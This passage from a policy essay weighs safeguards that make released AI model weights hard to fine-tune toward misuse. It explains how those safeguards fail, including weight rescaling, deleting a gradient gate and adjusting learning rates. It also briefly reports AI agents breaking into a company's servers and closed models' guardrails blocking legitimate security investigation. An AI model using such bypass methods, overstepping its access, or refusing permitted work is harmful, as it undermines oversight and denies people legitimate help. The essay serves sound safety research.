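The second cost includes whatever ability the attacker gives up by using a weaker model. If a free substitute is as good at the dangerous task, that cost is close to zero, and making the safeguard ten times harder to break achieves nothing. If no other open model has the dangerous ability, the safeguard could matter a great deal, though perhaps not for long. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months, and the gaps between competing open-weight developers are probably smaller. The availability of a good substitute also affects which attackers are worth trying to stop, since it helps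 a hobbyist as much as an expert.

Attackers can usually switch models more easily than lawful users can. A company that switches must retrain staff, retest its software and perhaps obtain approval again, while an attacker can skip these steps and needs the new model to be good at only one task.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They don't say which versions people modify, but anyone the filtering of Stable Diffusion 2.0 was meant to stop could keep using the older version 1.5. Illustrators who moved to version 2.0 still had to deal with the filter's drawbacks.

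### Users with no reason to leave

Most fine-tuners, like the legal-aid office, probably work on subjects far from anything a developer would restrict. If 100 of a filtered model's 10,000 fine-tuners work on viruses and all of them leave, the other 9,900 still have whatever protection the filtering provides.

Data on stripped models suggest that most people who adapt an open model aren't trying to remove its safeguards. The shares that 10a Labs reports imply roughly 3,800 stripped uploads based on Qwen by March 2026, about 2.5 percent of the Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face counted in August. A similar calculation for Llama gives about 11 percent. These percentages could be far off, because the two organisations count differently and one stripped model may have thousands of users.

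Even people who want an unrestricted model tend to take the one that is easiest to install. Ollama, a program for running models on a home computer, appears in the instructions of 43 percent of the programs that 10a Labs examined, while 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models accounts for 30 percent of the programs, mainly because Ollama offers it in its standard catalogue. The number of new programs also began to climb months before the surge in stripped models, at about the time Ollama matured. People might likewise stay with a safeguarded model if it were the default in popular software.

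Whether users end up with unprotected models depends on whether the safeguard works with existing software. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, three groups that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22 percent of recent downloads. Much of their work is compression, which destroys a SpecDef model's numerical stability. Many hobbyists therefore wouldn't find such a model where they usually look, and would end up with an unprotected one without rejecting the safeguarded one. A filtered model wouldn't have this problem because it compresses like any other.

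Specialists who lose knowledge they need are the most likely to leave a filtered model. A vaccine laboratory might switch to an unfiltered model or spend a few hours retraining the filtered one on its own papers. If an equally good unfiltered model is free, switching is easier, and the laboratory would have little reason to retrain.

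## Can legitimate users be spared the cost?

Fewer lawful users would leave a safeguarded model if the safeguard hindered only attackers. A developer can try to tell the two groups apart by the data they train on or by who they are. Once someone has downloaded all of a model's weights, the safeguard's effect can depend only on their training data. To treat users differently based on who they are, the developer has to withhold something, such as part of the model, a fuller version of it, or control over the training.

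### Curvature aimed at harmful data

SpecDef makes a model hard to train on anything. The natural refinement is to raise the curvature only in the directions used in training on harmful data. Rosati and colleagues cite a 2026 companion work on "distribution-specific curvature control", where a distribution is a source of training examples, such as papers on enhancing viruses. They say the guarantees in this line of research hold under specified assumptions about the attack.

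A simplified layer gives a sense of how different harmless data has to be. Suppose the layer stretches one direction by a factor α and leaves all others alone. Let each training example reach the layer as a list of numbers with length 1, and let c be its component along the stretched direction. With a squared-error loss, the next layer's weights then face a curvature of

1 + (α² − 1)c²

With α = 1,000, an attacker whose data lies entirely along that direction (c = 1) faces a curvature of one million. If the legal-aid office's letters have c = 0.0001, the curvature is 1.01 and the office would notice no difference. A vaccine laboratory with c = 0.1 faces a curvature of about 10,000. Its highest safe learning rate falls by the same factor, leaving it too low for most language models to learn anything. In this sketch, users are largely unaffected only if their overlap c is below about 0.001.

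A guarantee based on a sample of harmful data normally covers only new data from the same source. The laboratory would need a second guarantee, for harmless data, to be sure about its own papers.

The assumptions about the attack matter too, because an attacker can first rewrite the weights in an equivalent form that trains faster. This also sped up training on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model. Language models determine which words are relevant to each other by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Doubling the queries and halving the keys leaves the product unchanged but alters the speed of training. Rosati and colleagues rescaled a small BERT model (an older type of language model) this way after an unlearning procedure had suppressed one of its abilities, and the ability came back after 25 training steps instead of 280. This was a single pair of runs, but the rescaling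 needs no data or training, so a guaranteed number of steps is of little use unless it also holds for the fastest-training version an attacker can easily produce.

### Plateaus

Some data-specific methods instead flatten the loss on harmful data, by looking for weights where it barely changes in any direction. The gradient from harmful examples is close to zero there, so training on them hardly moves the weights. *Antibody* (2026) describes a defence designed to find such a region.

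*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, which also stresses plateaus, reports good results for learning harmless tasks with a method called BECON. The setting was a hosted service, where a company fine-tunes a model on data its customers upload. One-tenth of the training data was harmful and came from a different collection than the one used to build the defence. The table compares BECON with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2.

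| Task | Harmfulness, ordinary | Harmfulness, BECON | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 15.79 | 2.73 | 92.78 | 93.00 |
| News topics (AGNEWS) | 14.50 | 2.96 | 86.47 | 87.70 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 11.30 | 2.48 | 11.63 | 15.33 |

The fine-tunability cost is slightly negative on all three tasks, meaning that fine-tuning works slightly better with the safeguard. Part of this gain may come from the contamination, since a model that ignores the contaminated tenth of its data can learn more from the rest. The gain could disappear on clean data. Other defences have also passed these same easy tasks, and none of the tasks is close to a restricted subject.

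I would expect much less from plateaus against someone who holds the weights.

An attacker who trains only on harmful data can offset a gradient that is a hundred times too small by raising the learning rate a hundredfold. The most common optimizers make this correction automatically, because they divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size. If a customer's dataset is nine-tenths harmless, the harmless gradients dominate that average, so the harmful ones stay small after the division. Rosati and colleagues argue that simply flattening the loss is unlikely to work because it allows larger stable learning rates, though they think more selective flattening might give some resistance.

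### Partly locked releases

A developer could release nearly all of a model's weights and lock a small part that controls which examples the model can learn from. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind Booster, proposes such a part, called the Unidirectional Safety Gate. It sits after the model's last main layer. Text passes through it normally, so the model answers as before. During training, the gate blocks gradients from harmful examples before they reach the earlier layers, so those examples don't change these layers.

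To build the gate, the developer runs about 100 harmful questions and answers through the model and records the internal state h that each one produces. The developer then finds the directions in which none of these states has any component, and constructs a matrix W that keeps only those directions. The gate uses the ratio

r = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

which is zero for the harmful examples used to build it and higher for states that lie further outside the harmful region. If r is at or below a threshold τ, the gate sets the gradient to zero.

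Suppose a state had only two numbers and every harmful state pointed along the first. W would then keep only the second number. A tenant's letter with the state (1, 1) has a ratio of 0.71, while a virology paper at (1, 0.1) has a ratio of about 0.10. With τ at 0.15, the model learns from the letter but not the paper.

The gated models lost almost no capability. On 2,000 general instructions, they scored the same as the originals, 66.0 percent for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 60.0 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

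The gate also resisted harmful fine-tuning in one test, where the success rate of harmful requests rose from 1 to 74 percent on the unprotected Llama but stayed at 1 percent on the gated model. The set-up made this almost inevitable, because the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that Huang and colleagues had used to build the gate, with a threshold high enough to block them all, so the earlier layers had nothing to learn from. An attacker would normally use other data. Huang and colleagues found that when some unfamiliar harmful examples get past the gate, it usually survives small updates, but large enough ones can breach it.

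In tests on two of the three datasets, the same strict threshold let through all the harmless examples. On BeaverTails, the hardest dataset, it let through 79 percent for Qwen and 69 percent for Llama. The gate discards the harmless examples that most resemble harmful ones, so collecting more data may not make up for the loss. For a vaccine laboratory, those examples could be the core of the dataset. The percentages also don't measure how good the finished model will be. The paper's main experiments measure resistance and unchanged answers, not learning on harmless tasks.

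Training on harmless data doesn't appear to close the gate to such data. During four passes over Alpaca, the share of examples getting through never fell below 75 percent, even in the worst case. But Huang and colleagues kept readjusting the threshold to block 95 percent of harmful examples, and a developer can't make those adjustments after releasing the model.

The gate may also be unable to cover a whole subject. Each new harmful example rules out more directions, and the exact version runs out of directions after only tens of examples. An approximate version handles more examples, but the harmful and harmless ratios overlap when the set is large enough. Restricting weapons-related virology would probably take far more than 100 examples.

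### What the lock requires

The gate protects nothing if an attacker can remove it. It has two layers, one that multiplies the state by a number that depends on h and W, and another that divides by the same number. Together they leave the state unchanged, so by the chain rule they would also leave the gradient unchanged. An added instruction blocks the gradient by setting it to zero below the threshold. Anyone who can delete the two layers and that instruction would recover the original model with no loss of ability.

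Huang and colleagues therefore assume that attackers can't easily delete, bypass, replace or retrain the locked part. They also assume that the attacker has only one high-end processor and about 100 harmful examples, which is roughly the hobbyist tier. They suggest freezing, encryption, or merging the gate with neighbouring computations so that removing it takes reconstruction work, but they don't claim to have a finished product. Freezing does little by itself, because an attacker who writes the training program can unfreeze whatever the program loads.

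A lock strong enough to resist tampering would also restrict lawful users. Tools that compress, merge and convert models read and rewrite the weights, so they would need special support for the locked part. If that part ran only on the developer's servers, a hospital could no longer keep the whole model on its premises. Safety researchers couldn't freely alter the locked part, and outside evaluators couldn't remove it. If the gate wrongly blocked a laboratory's papers, the laboratory would have to ask the developer to fix the error.

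### Removable knowledge

With data filtering, a developer who wants both a restricted and a full model has to train twice. Gradient routing is a way to get both from one training run. The developer sets aside a block of weights and labels the training documents. Restricted documents update only the reserved block:

θ_reserved ← θ_reserved − η g_reserved

while ordinary documents update the shared weights. Deleting the reserved block afterwards gives the public version, and keeping it gives the full one.

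Nothing in this procedure is meant to obstruct later training, so the legal-aid office should be able to fine-tune the public version about as easily as a filtered model. Evaluators could also compare two versions that differ only in the reserved block, which they can't do with filtering.

How much general ability the public version loses depends on how much the model relies on the reserved block for ordinary tasks. It may come to rely on the block because both sets of weights run together during training. Restricted knowledge could also end up in the shared weights, especially from documents that the developer failed to label. A fair test would compare the public version with the full one on general ability, and with a filtered model of the same size on restricted knowledge.

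Specialists using the public version lose about as much domain knowledge as they would with filtering, since the developer still has to decide which papers count as restricted. Any harmless papers it labels as restricted would go into the reserved block and disappear from the public version. Unlike with filtering, a vaccine laboratory with the full version would still have them.

As with filtering, deleting the block doesn't guarantee slow relearning. In a small example from Rosati and colleagues, a model has one weight, a, and predicts aX, where X is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is X. With a = 0, its output contains no information about the answer. One training step at a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1, and every prediction is correct. The model recovers this quickly because it already had X, the feature it needs. In a language model, general biology in the shared weights might similarly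 provide the features needed for relearning.

If the model instead predicts abX, releasing it with a = 0 and b = 1 again allows recovery in one step. If both weights are zero, the gradient is also zero and plain training can't change them. Both releases predict zero for every input, so the difference in relearning comes from the weights the deletion leaves behind. An attacker could still make the second model trainable by setting its weights to small random values.

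### Training on the developer's machines

A hosted service gives the developer control over the training program, and with it the chance to interfere with harmful training as it happens.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this by comparing two gradients at each step, one from the customer's data and one from an example of safe behaviour. The method removes any part of the customer's update that conflicts with safety and leaves the rest unchanged. In a simplified example, the customer's gradient is (3, −4) and the safety gradient is (0, 1). Their dot product is −4, which means the step would make the model less safe. Removing the second component leaves (3, 0), which does no harm to safety but reduces the customer's loss only 36 percent as much (9 against 25). Customers whose data rarely conflicts with safety lose almost nothing, but those working on sensitive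 material could have their progress slowed like this at most steps.

Other methods give each example a weight. *Antibody* adds weights to its plateau to limit how much the model learns from harmful examples. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method gave harmful data consistently lower weights than harmless data, even when 90 percent of the dataset was harmful. That is a hard test of contamination, but it is less informative about a set of vaccine papers that are all harmless and all look a little suspicious.

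A hosted service can turn the restriction off for a laboratory it trusts, which then gets the full model and can train it in the ordinary way. A safeguard inside a public file can't make this exception, because everyone downloads the same file. However, a laboratory using the hosted service has to send its data to the developer, and it usually can't inspect the weights or keep using a model that the developer retires. If the service let customers download the finished weights, they could tamper with those like any others.

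### Full versions for vetted users

Some approved users will want the weights themselves, and each copy adds to the risk of a leak. If every recipient has a chance q of leaking the full version in a given year, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the full version, an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with 10 recipients, 39 percent with 50 and 87 percent with 200. A single leak is enough to let casual users get the full version. A developer who takes the restriction seriously will therefore keep the list of recipients short or give approved users only hosted access.

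Short lists favour large institutions. A university can vouch for its staff and has lawyers to sign agreements, while an independent researcher may have nobody to do either. A small biotechnology firm might give up if approval takes months. Export rules or the developer's own caution could exclude whole countries, including some where a vaccine laboratory would be most useful. Unaffiliated developers now do much of the work of adapting open models, so this would be a large change. Some of the outside researchers who have used DeepSeek-R1's open weights for safety studies would probably not have qualified for a vetted scheme.

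Releasing a model in stages could make the exclusion temporary. The developer might begin with hosted access, then give the weights to vetted groups, and publish them if no serious misuse appears. Casper and colleagues list staged deployment of open-weight models among the field's open technical problems. Misuse of a hosted model, which the developer can monitor and restrict, may be a poor guide to what people will do with the weights, and publishing them is the only stage the developer can't reverse.

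### Which costs each remedy removes

| Remedy | Capability cost | Fine-tunability cost | Domain knowledge cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance limited to harmful data | Can be close to zero | Small for distant subjects, uncertain for close ones | Existing knowledge can stay, but adding more may be hard |
| Partly locked release | Close to zero in tests | Small for distant subjects; the gate may ignore examples close to the restricted one | Existing knowledge stays, but adding more may be hard |
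| Removable knowledge | Depends on how cleanly the block comes out | Probably small | Removed only for people with the full version |
| Hosted or vetted access to the full model | Removed for approved users | Small, or none if the developer lifts the restrictions | Removed for approved users |

The legal-aid office could do reasonably well under any of these if it can run a partly locked model and is allowed to send tenants' letters to a hosted service. The hardest case is a hospital virology unit that can't use a hosted service because its patient data can't leave the building. Its work is also too close to the restricted subject for it to rely on a safeguard that sorts by data. It therefore needs its own copy of the full weights, the option a cautious developer has the most reason to refuse.

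## When do the costs justify a lower target?

No remedy spares every lawful user, so a developer has to decide how large a burden is acceptable and whom the safeguards should protect against. Casper and colleagues ask researchers for a "precise balance" between removing harmful capabilities and degrading benign ones, so that safer models can compete with less safe ones. They pose this as a problem for work on tamper-resistant unlearning and don't say where the balance lies. It is probably different for a model that helps people write scam emails than for one that helps them make a virus.

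### Comparing targets

For a safeguard aimed at attacker tier t, the net value is

V(t) = Σ H_g × S_g(t) × N_g − K_stay(t) − K_leave(t)

where Σ means adding up the results for each group of attackers g.

- **H_g** is expected harm: the extra damage per year, in dollars, that the group would do with an unprotected copy of the model, compared with having no such model. A rare disaster counts as its probability times its damage.
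- **S_g(t)** is the share of that harm the safeguard stops. It falls if somebody publishes a stripped copy.
- **N_g** is the share of the group, weighted by harm, that has no unprotected substitute.
- **K_stay(t)** is what lawful users lose if they keep the safeguarded model, through worse answers, extra training or missing knowledge.
- **K_leave(t)** is what lawful users lose if they switch, including any protection against accidents that they give up.

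The sum can include accidental harm as another group. With no safeguard, V is zero, so a developer should pick the tier with the highest V, or add nothing if V is negative for every tier. The formula leaves out what the developer spends building the safeguard. It also treats a dollar lost by a hospital as equal to a dollar saved by a scam victim, which some people will reject.

Substitute models reduce the harm a safeguard can prevent, but they also limit what lawful users lose. A firm that would lose $5,000 by staying with the safeguarded model can switch to a substitute for $600 if it notices the problem in time.

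### Two examples with invented numbers

Suppose a developer can choose between two safeguards. The light one targets casual users and hobbyists, and stops 40 percent of the harm they would do but none of the harm experts would do. The heavy one also targets experts, and stops 60 percent of the harm from casual users and hobbyists and 10 percent of the harm from experts.

The model has 10,000 lawful fine-tuning projects a year. The light safeguard costs each project $100 and none leave, so the total cost is $1.0 million. Under the heavy safeguard, 7,000 projects stay at a cost of $800 each and 3,000 leave at a cost of $600 each, for a total of $7.4 million.

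In the scam example, the model is good at writing fraudulent messages, but other models can do the same job. Most of the harm comes from casual attackers. In the epidemic example, the model is unusually good at virology, and each year there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that experts use it to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. At $5 million per life, the damage would be $500 billion, so the expected harm is $250 million a year.

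| | Scam example | Epidemic example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, casual attackers | $20 million | $5 million |
| Expected harm, experts | $10 million | $250 million |
| Casual attackers with no substitute | 50% | 80% |
| Experts with no substitute | 20% | 80% |
| Harm prevented, light safeguard | $4.0 million | $1.6 million |
| Harm prevented, heavy safeguard | $6.2 million | $22.4 million |
| **Net value, light safeguard** | **$3.0 million** | **$0.6 million** |
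| **Net value, heavy safeguard** | **−$1.2 million** | **$15.0 million** |

In the scam example, the heavy safeguard prevents 20 × 0.6 × 0.5 = $6.0 million of harm from casual misusers but only 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = $0.2 million from experts, who mostly get through or use another model. Compared with the light safeguard, it costs lawful users $6.4 million more and prevents only $2.2 million more harm, so the light safeguard is the better choice.

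In the epidemic example, the heavy safeguard stops only one in ten attempts by experts, but it is still the better choice because stopping those attempts is worth an expected $20 million a year.

Some evidence on the size of such a risk comes from a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 has since done so. The 1 in 2,000 in the example is about a twenty-fourth of the 1.2-point difference between those estimates. No one knows whether any single open-weight model could account for that much.

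### What would change the answer

The heavy safeguard's apparently large advantage in the epidemic example depends on four inputs that nobody knows well. The table shows how far each input could change, with the others fixed, before the heavy safeguard stopped being the best choice.

| Input | Assumed value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that experts start an epidemic with the model | 0.05% | 0.014% |
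| Share of expert harm stopped | 10% | 2.8% |
| Share of attackers with no substitute | 80% | 26% |
| Total cost to lawful users | $7.4 million | $21.8 million |

An error of a factor of three or four in any of these estimates could change whether the costs justify a lower target. The estimate of lawful users' costs is the least likely to be that far off, because a developer can measure them by fine-tuning the model on harmless tasks with and without the safeguards. The probability of an epidemic could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The share of expert harm stopped could be zero, since existing safeguards have done poorly in outside tests. The share without a substitute can fall sharply within a week if a rival releases a similar model.

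So for a model that could contribute to mass casualties, better measurements of fine-tunability would rarely determine the choice of target. They matter much more in the scam example. If a more precise design cut the heavy safeguard's cost from $7.4 million to below $3.2 million, it would be a better choice than the light one in that example too.

### Arguments for a lower target

One argument for a lower target is that nearly all the people a strong safeguard burdens have no intention of misusing the model, and open models are worth a lot to them. Revolut, a European online bank, says that moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models cut its coding costs by 90 percent, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues more broadly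 that the greater risk now lies in what government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. It objects to regulation, but anyone who values cheap, adaptable models for the same reasons should also dislike a safeguard that makes them expensive to adapt.

This is a good argument against some safeguards, but not specifically against those with high targets. The total burden depends on how many people a safeguard affects and how much it hinders each of them, which varies greatly by method. Data filtering places almost no burden on the legal-aid office and offers some resistance to skilled attackers, while SpecDef would stop the office from training at all and barely delay an expert.

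Another argument for a lower target is that strong safeguards don't stop experts anyway. But a measure can fail against experts and still be useful, so Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, goes too far when he calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends content filters and similar tools that anyone can switch off, because they still prevent accidents and hinder unsophisticated users. This is probably the clearest official support for a low target, though the institute recommends these tools alongside other measures.

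The opposing argument is that a safeguard needn't stop many experts if each one could do enormous damage. In the epidemic example, stopping 2.8 percent of them would be enough. But no current test could distinguish 2.8 percent from zero, so a developer who imposed a heavy burden on lawful users to stop so small a share would be relying on an effect that nobody can observe.

The argument from substitutes has had the most influence on actual releases. If a model without its safeguards is no more dangerous than existing open models, there is little reason to make the safeguards hard to remove. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used this argument for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes training versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and testing them on tasks related to weapons and hacking. These versions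 did no better than existing open models, so the company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

This is hard to fault for a single model but less convincing across many releases, because Tse and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable. If ten developers in turn each release a model 10 percent more dangerous than the best one available, the last is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting point (1.1¹⁰), even though each developer added little. Zhang adds that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. A developer's safeguard would also be more useful if rival developers added theirs at the same time, since N would then rise for everyone.

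### Arguments for a higher target

The case for a higher target starts from the claim that capable attackers do most of the harm. This claim conflates two kinds of capability, even for mass-casualty weapons, where it seems obvious. Removing a safeguard takes different skills from making a pathogen, and AI may supply much of the skill needed to make one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* found that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks with help from language models.

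Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to mid-2025 models affected people's laboratory skills. The results led most forecasters to lower their estimates of the risk slightly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters also predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial is weak reassurance about current ones.

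If AI does make novices dangerous, a light safeguard can prevent more harm. Suppose that $100 million of the $250 million in the epidemic example comes from people who could defeat at most a hobbyist-level safeguard. The light safeguard's net value then rises to about $33 million and the heavy one's to $55 million. The heavy one is still worth more, but a developer that could only manage the light one would have a strong reason to add it. Such people may not stay at the hobbyist level for long, though. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that AI systems may help users restore abilities that a developer has filtered out of biological models.

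A second consideration, which Tse and colleagues stress, is that one expert can undo the protection for everybody by publishing a stripped copy. Let q be the share of the light safeguard's protection that disappears in this way. In the scam example, its net value becomes

4.0 × (1 − q) − 1.0

in millions of dollars, which reaches zero at q = 75 percent. With stripped copies as easy to find as they are now, q could well be higher than that.

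If sharing makes the light safeguard in the scam example worthless, the developer's best choice is to add no safeguard rather than a heavier one. The heavy safeguard loses $1.2 million even if nobody publishes a copy of the model with it removed. A higher target solves the sharing problem only if it stops every team that could remove the safeguard and would publish the result, and no existing method has come close to that.

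A developer also can't recall released weights. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, relies on this in his warnings about open models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. He thinks the imbalance between attack and defence is worst in biology, where a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences would take years to build. Critics accuse Anthropic, which sells closed models, of protecting its business, but its motives don't change the fact that released weights can't be recalled.

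The irreversibility of releasing weights supports a higher target less than it first appears to, because the developer can't improve the safeguard in copies already released, while attackers can keep looking for better methods for as long as those copies exist. A method that stops 10 percent of the harm from expert attackers in the first year may stop none in the third. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to be reluctant to rely on tamper resistance for a truly dangerous model, and to ask whether to publish its weights at all.

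### Withholding the weights

Some people would keep dangerous weights private instead of releasing them with a burdensome safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute lists this among its strategies and calls it a potentially strong defence. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models (2025)* advises developers to start with closed or restricted access, and to publish weights only once they are confident enough that they can manage the risks.

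Withholding the weights would make sense in the epidemic example but not in the scam example. Suppose that keeping the model on the developer's servers stops 95 percent of the harm from attackers who have no substitute for it, and that lacking the weights costs lawful users $5,000 per project, or $50 million in all. In the epidemic example, withholding prevents about $194 million of harm, for a net value of $144 million, almost ten times that of the heavy safeguard. In the scam example, it prevents $11 million of harm, for a net loss of $39 million.

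If a model is dangerous enough to justify a heavy burden on lawful users to stop one expert in ten, it is probably dangerous enough to keep private. A burdensome safeguard is therefore the best option only in a fairly narrow range of cases. Either lawful users would have to value having the weights very highly (more than about $17,900 per project in the epidemic example), or the safeguard would have to work much better than current ones do. This objection doesn't apply to safeguards that burden users little, such as well-targeted data filtering, because developers can add them whether or not they later publish the weights.

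Withholding weights also harms legitimate users, such as the hospital virology unit that can't send patient data outside the building. It removes some ways to make models safer, too. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is because they could study open weights directly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that if a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. Amodei similarly calls harmless open-weight models a public good, and he denies ever having asked for a ban on open weights.

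The choice needn't be permanent. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then offered it more widely through a hosted service, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, cite this as an example for others to follow. *Beyond the Binary (2026)* also argues for tiers of release instead of a choice between open and closed.

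### Defences outside the model

Another way to avoid burdening fine-tuners is to make attacks harder to carry out, whatever model the attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and the sequences they ask for. Software companies can fix vulnerabilities faster. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, conclude that society can't rely on prevention alone once weights are public. They made resilience to misuse one of their four main research areas.

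Such defences have an advantage that the formula makes clear. A safeguard's benefit is multiplied by N, because it does nothing against an attacker who uses another model. DNA screening works against that attacker too. If screening removes a share r of the harm from every group, its benefit is

r × Σ H_g

with no N in it. It also leaves less for a safeguard to prevent. If outside defences cut expert harm in the epidemic example by three-quarters, to $62.5 million, the heavy safeguard's net value falls to zero and the light one wins.

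In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent with mandatory screening of DNA orders, closed weights for frontier models and protection against jailbreaks. The experts judged these measures as a package, so their estimates don't isolate how much screening would achieve if the weights were open.

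Outside defences are also slow to build and depend on people the developer doesn't control, so a company deciding on a release now has to work with the screening that already exists. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue for combining technical safeguards with societal preparedness and new standards. That seems right, as long as each measure does enough good to justify the burden it adds, even when it is one of several layers.

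### Biology

The case for a high target is strongest in biology, because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people. Developers may also be able to raise the target there without burdening most users, by filtering the training data. Thinking Machines calls whether this works an open research question, since a capable model might work out what the filter removed.

The remaining burden falls on a small group whose work is unusually valuable to society. A filter that delays a vaccine by a month could cause more expected deaths than it prevents, and an average over 10,000 fine-tuners would not show this. For biology, K_stay should therefore include the public's losses from slower research as well as the laboratories' own losses.

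### Cybersecurity

A high target is much harder to justify in cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues describe offensive and defensive hacking skills as closely intertwined, and doubt that filtering could limit one without the other. Removing hacking knowledge from a model would weaken the security teams that a safeguard is supposed to help.

Safeguards on closed models have already blocked legitimate security work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate using advanced closed models. CBS News reports that the models' guardrails wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

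The companies may be too optimistic that defenders will gain more than attackers. Zhang observes that an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender has to guard every route, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term. Even so, a safeguard isn't worthwhile if it deprives defenders of a useful tool and attackers can find a substitute within months. Giving defenders a head start looks better. Anthropic did this by giving a small group of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could prepare before the public had access.

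### Sexual imagery

Sexual abuse imagery resembles the scam example. Many people with little skill cause the harm, usually with tools that others have prepared, and no single user causes much of it. A low target is therefore appropriate against these attackers. Lawful users don't need a model that can produce child abuse material, so a precise filter should barely affect them. The filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0 hurt illustrators because it was imprecise.

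Bengio and colleagues consider the science in this area fairly mature. They see the main obstacles as getting developers to adopt common standards and making safeguards that people can't easily remove. Unprotected image models are already widely used for this purpose, which limits what a new safeguard can achieve. A safeguard matters more for a much better image or video generator, because attackers can't yet get the same realism elsewhere. Copies with the safeguard removed would be especially damaging here because most attackers depend on them, so taking them off popular websites may matter as much as the safeguard itself.

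### How long a model stays ahead

N depends mostly on time. If a model is in use for T months and an equally good unprotected model appears after L months, then roughly

N = L / T

If T is two years, the 26 percent break-even in the epidemic example corresponds to a lead of a little over six months. A shorter lead wouldn't justify the heavy safeguard, even though the model could help cause an epidemic.

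Few open-weight models are likely to have that long. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open model about six months behind the closed frontier. An open-weight model that matched the closed frontier might therefore lead its open rivals by about six months, and most open models would lead by less. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found open models four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten.

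Tse and colleagues recommend reserving the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the closed frontier, and asking for only light measures for those well below it. For choosing a tamper-resistance target, other open-weight models are the better comparison, because an attacker can't download a closed model to retrain it. An open model could trail the closed frontier by months and still be the most dangerous model he could retrain.

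When a developer's lead is short, withholding the weights also becomes easier to justify. The developer could keep them private until a substitute appears, so that lawful users wait half a year instead of working with a burdensome safeguard for two years. But this approach depends on another developer releasing first, and it offers no guidance to that developer.
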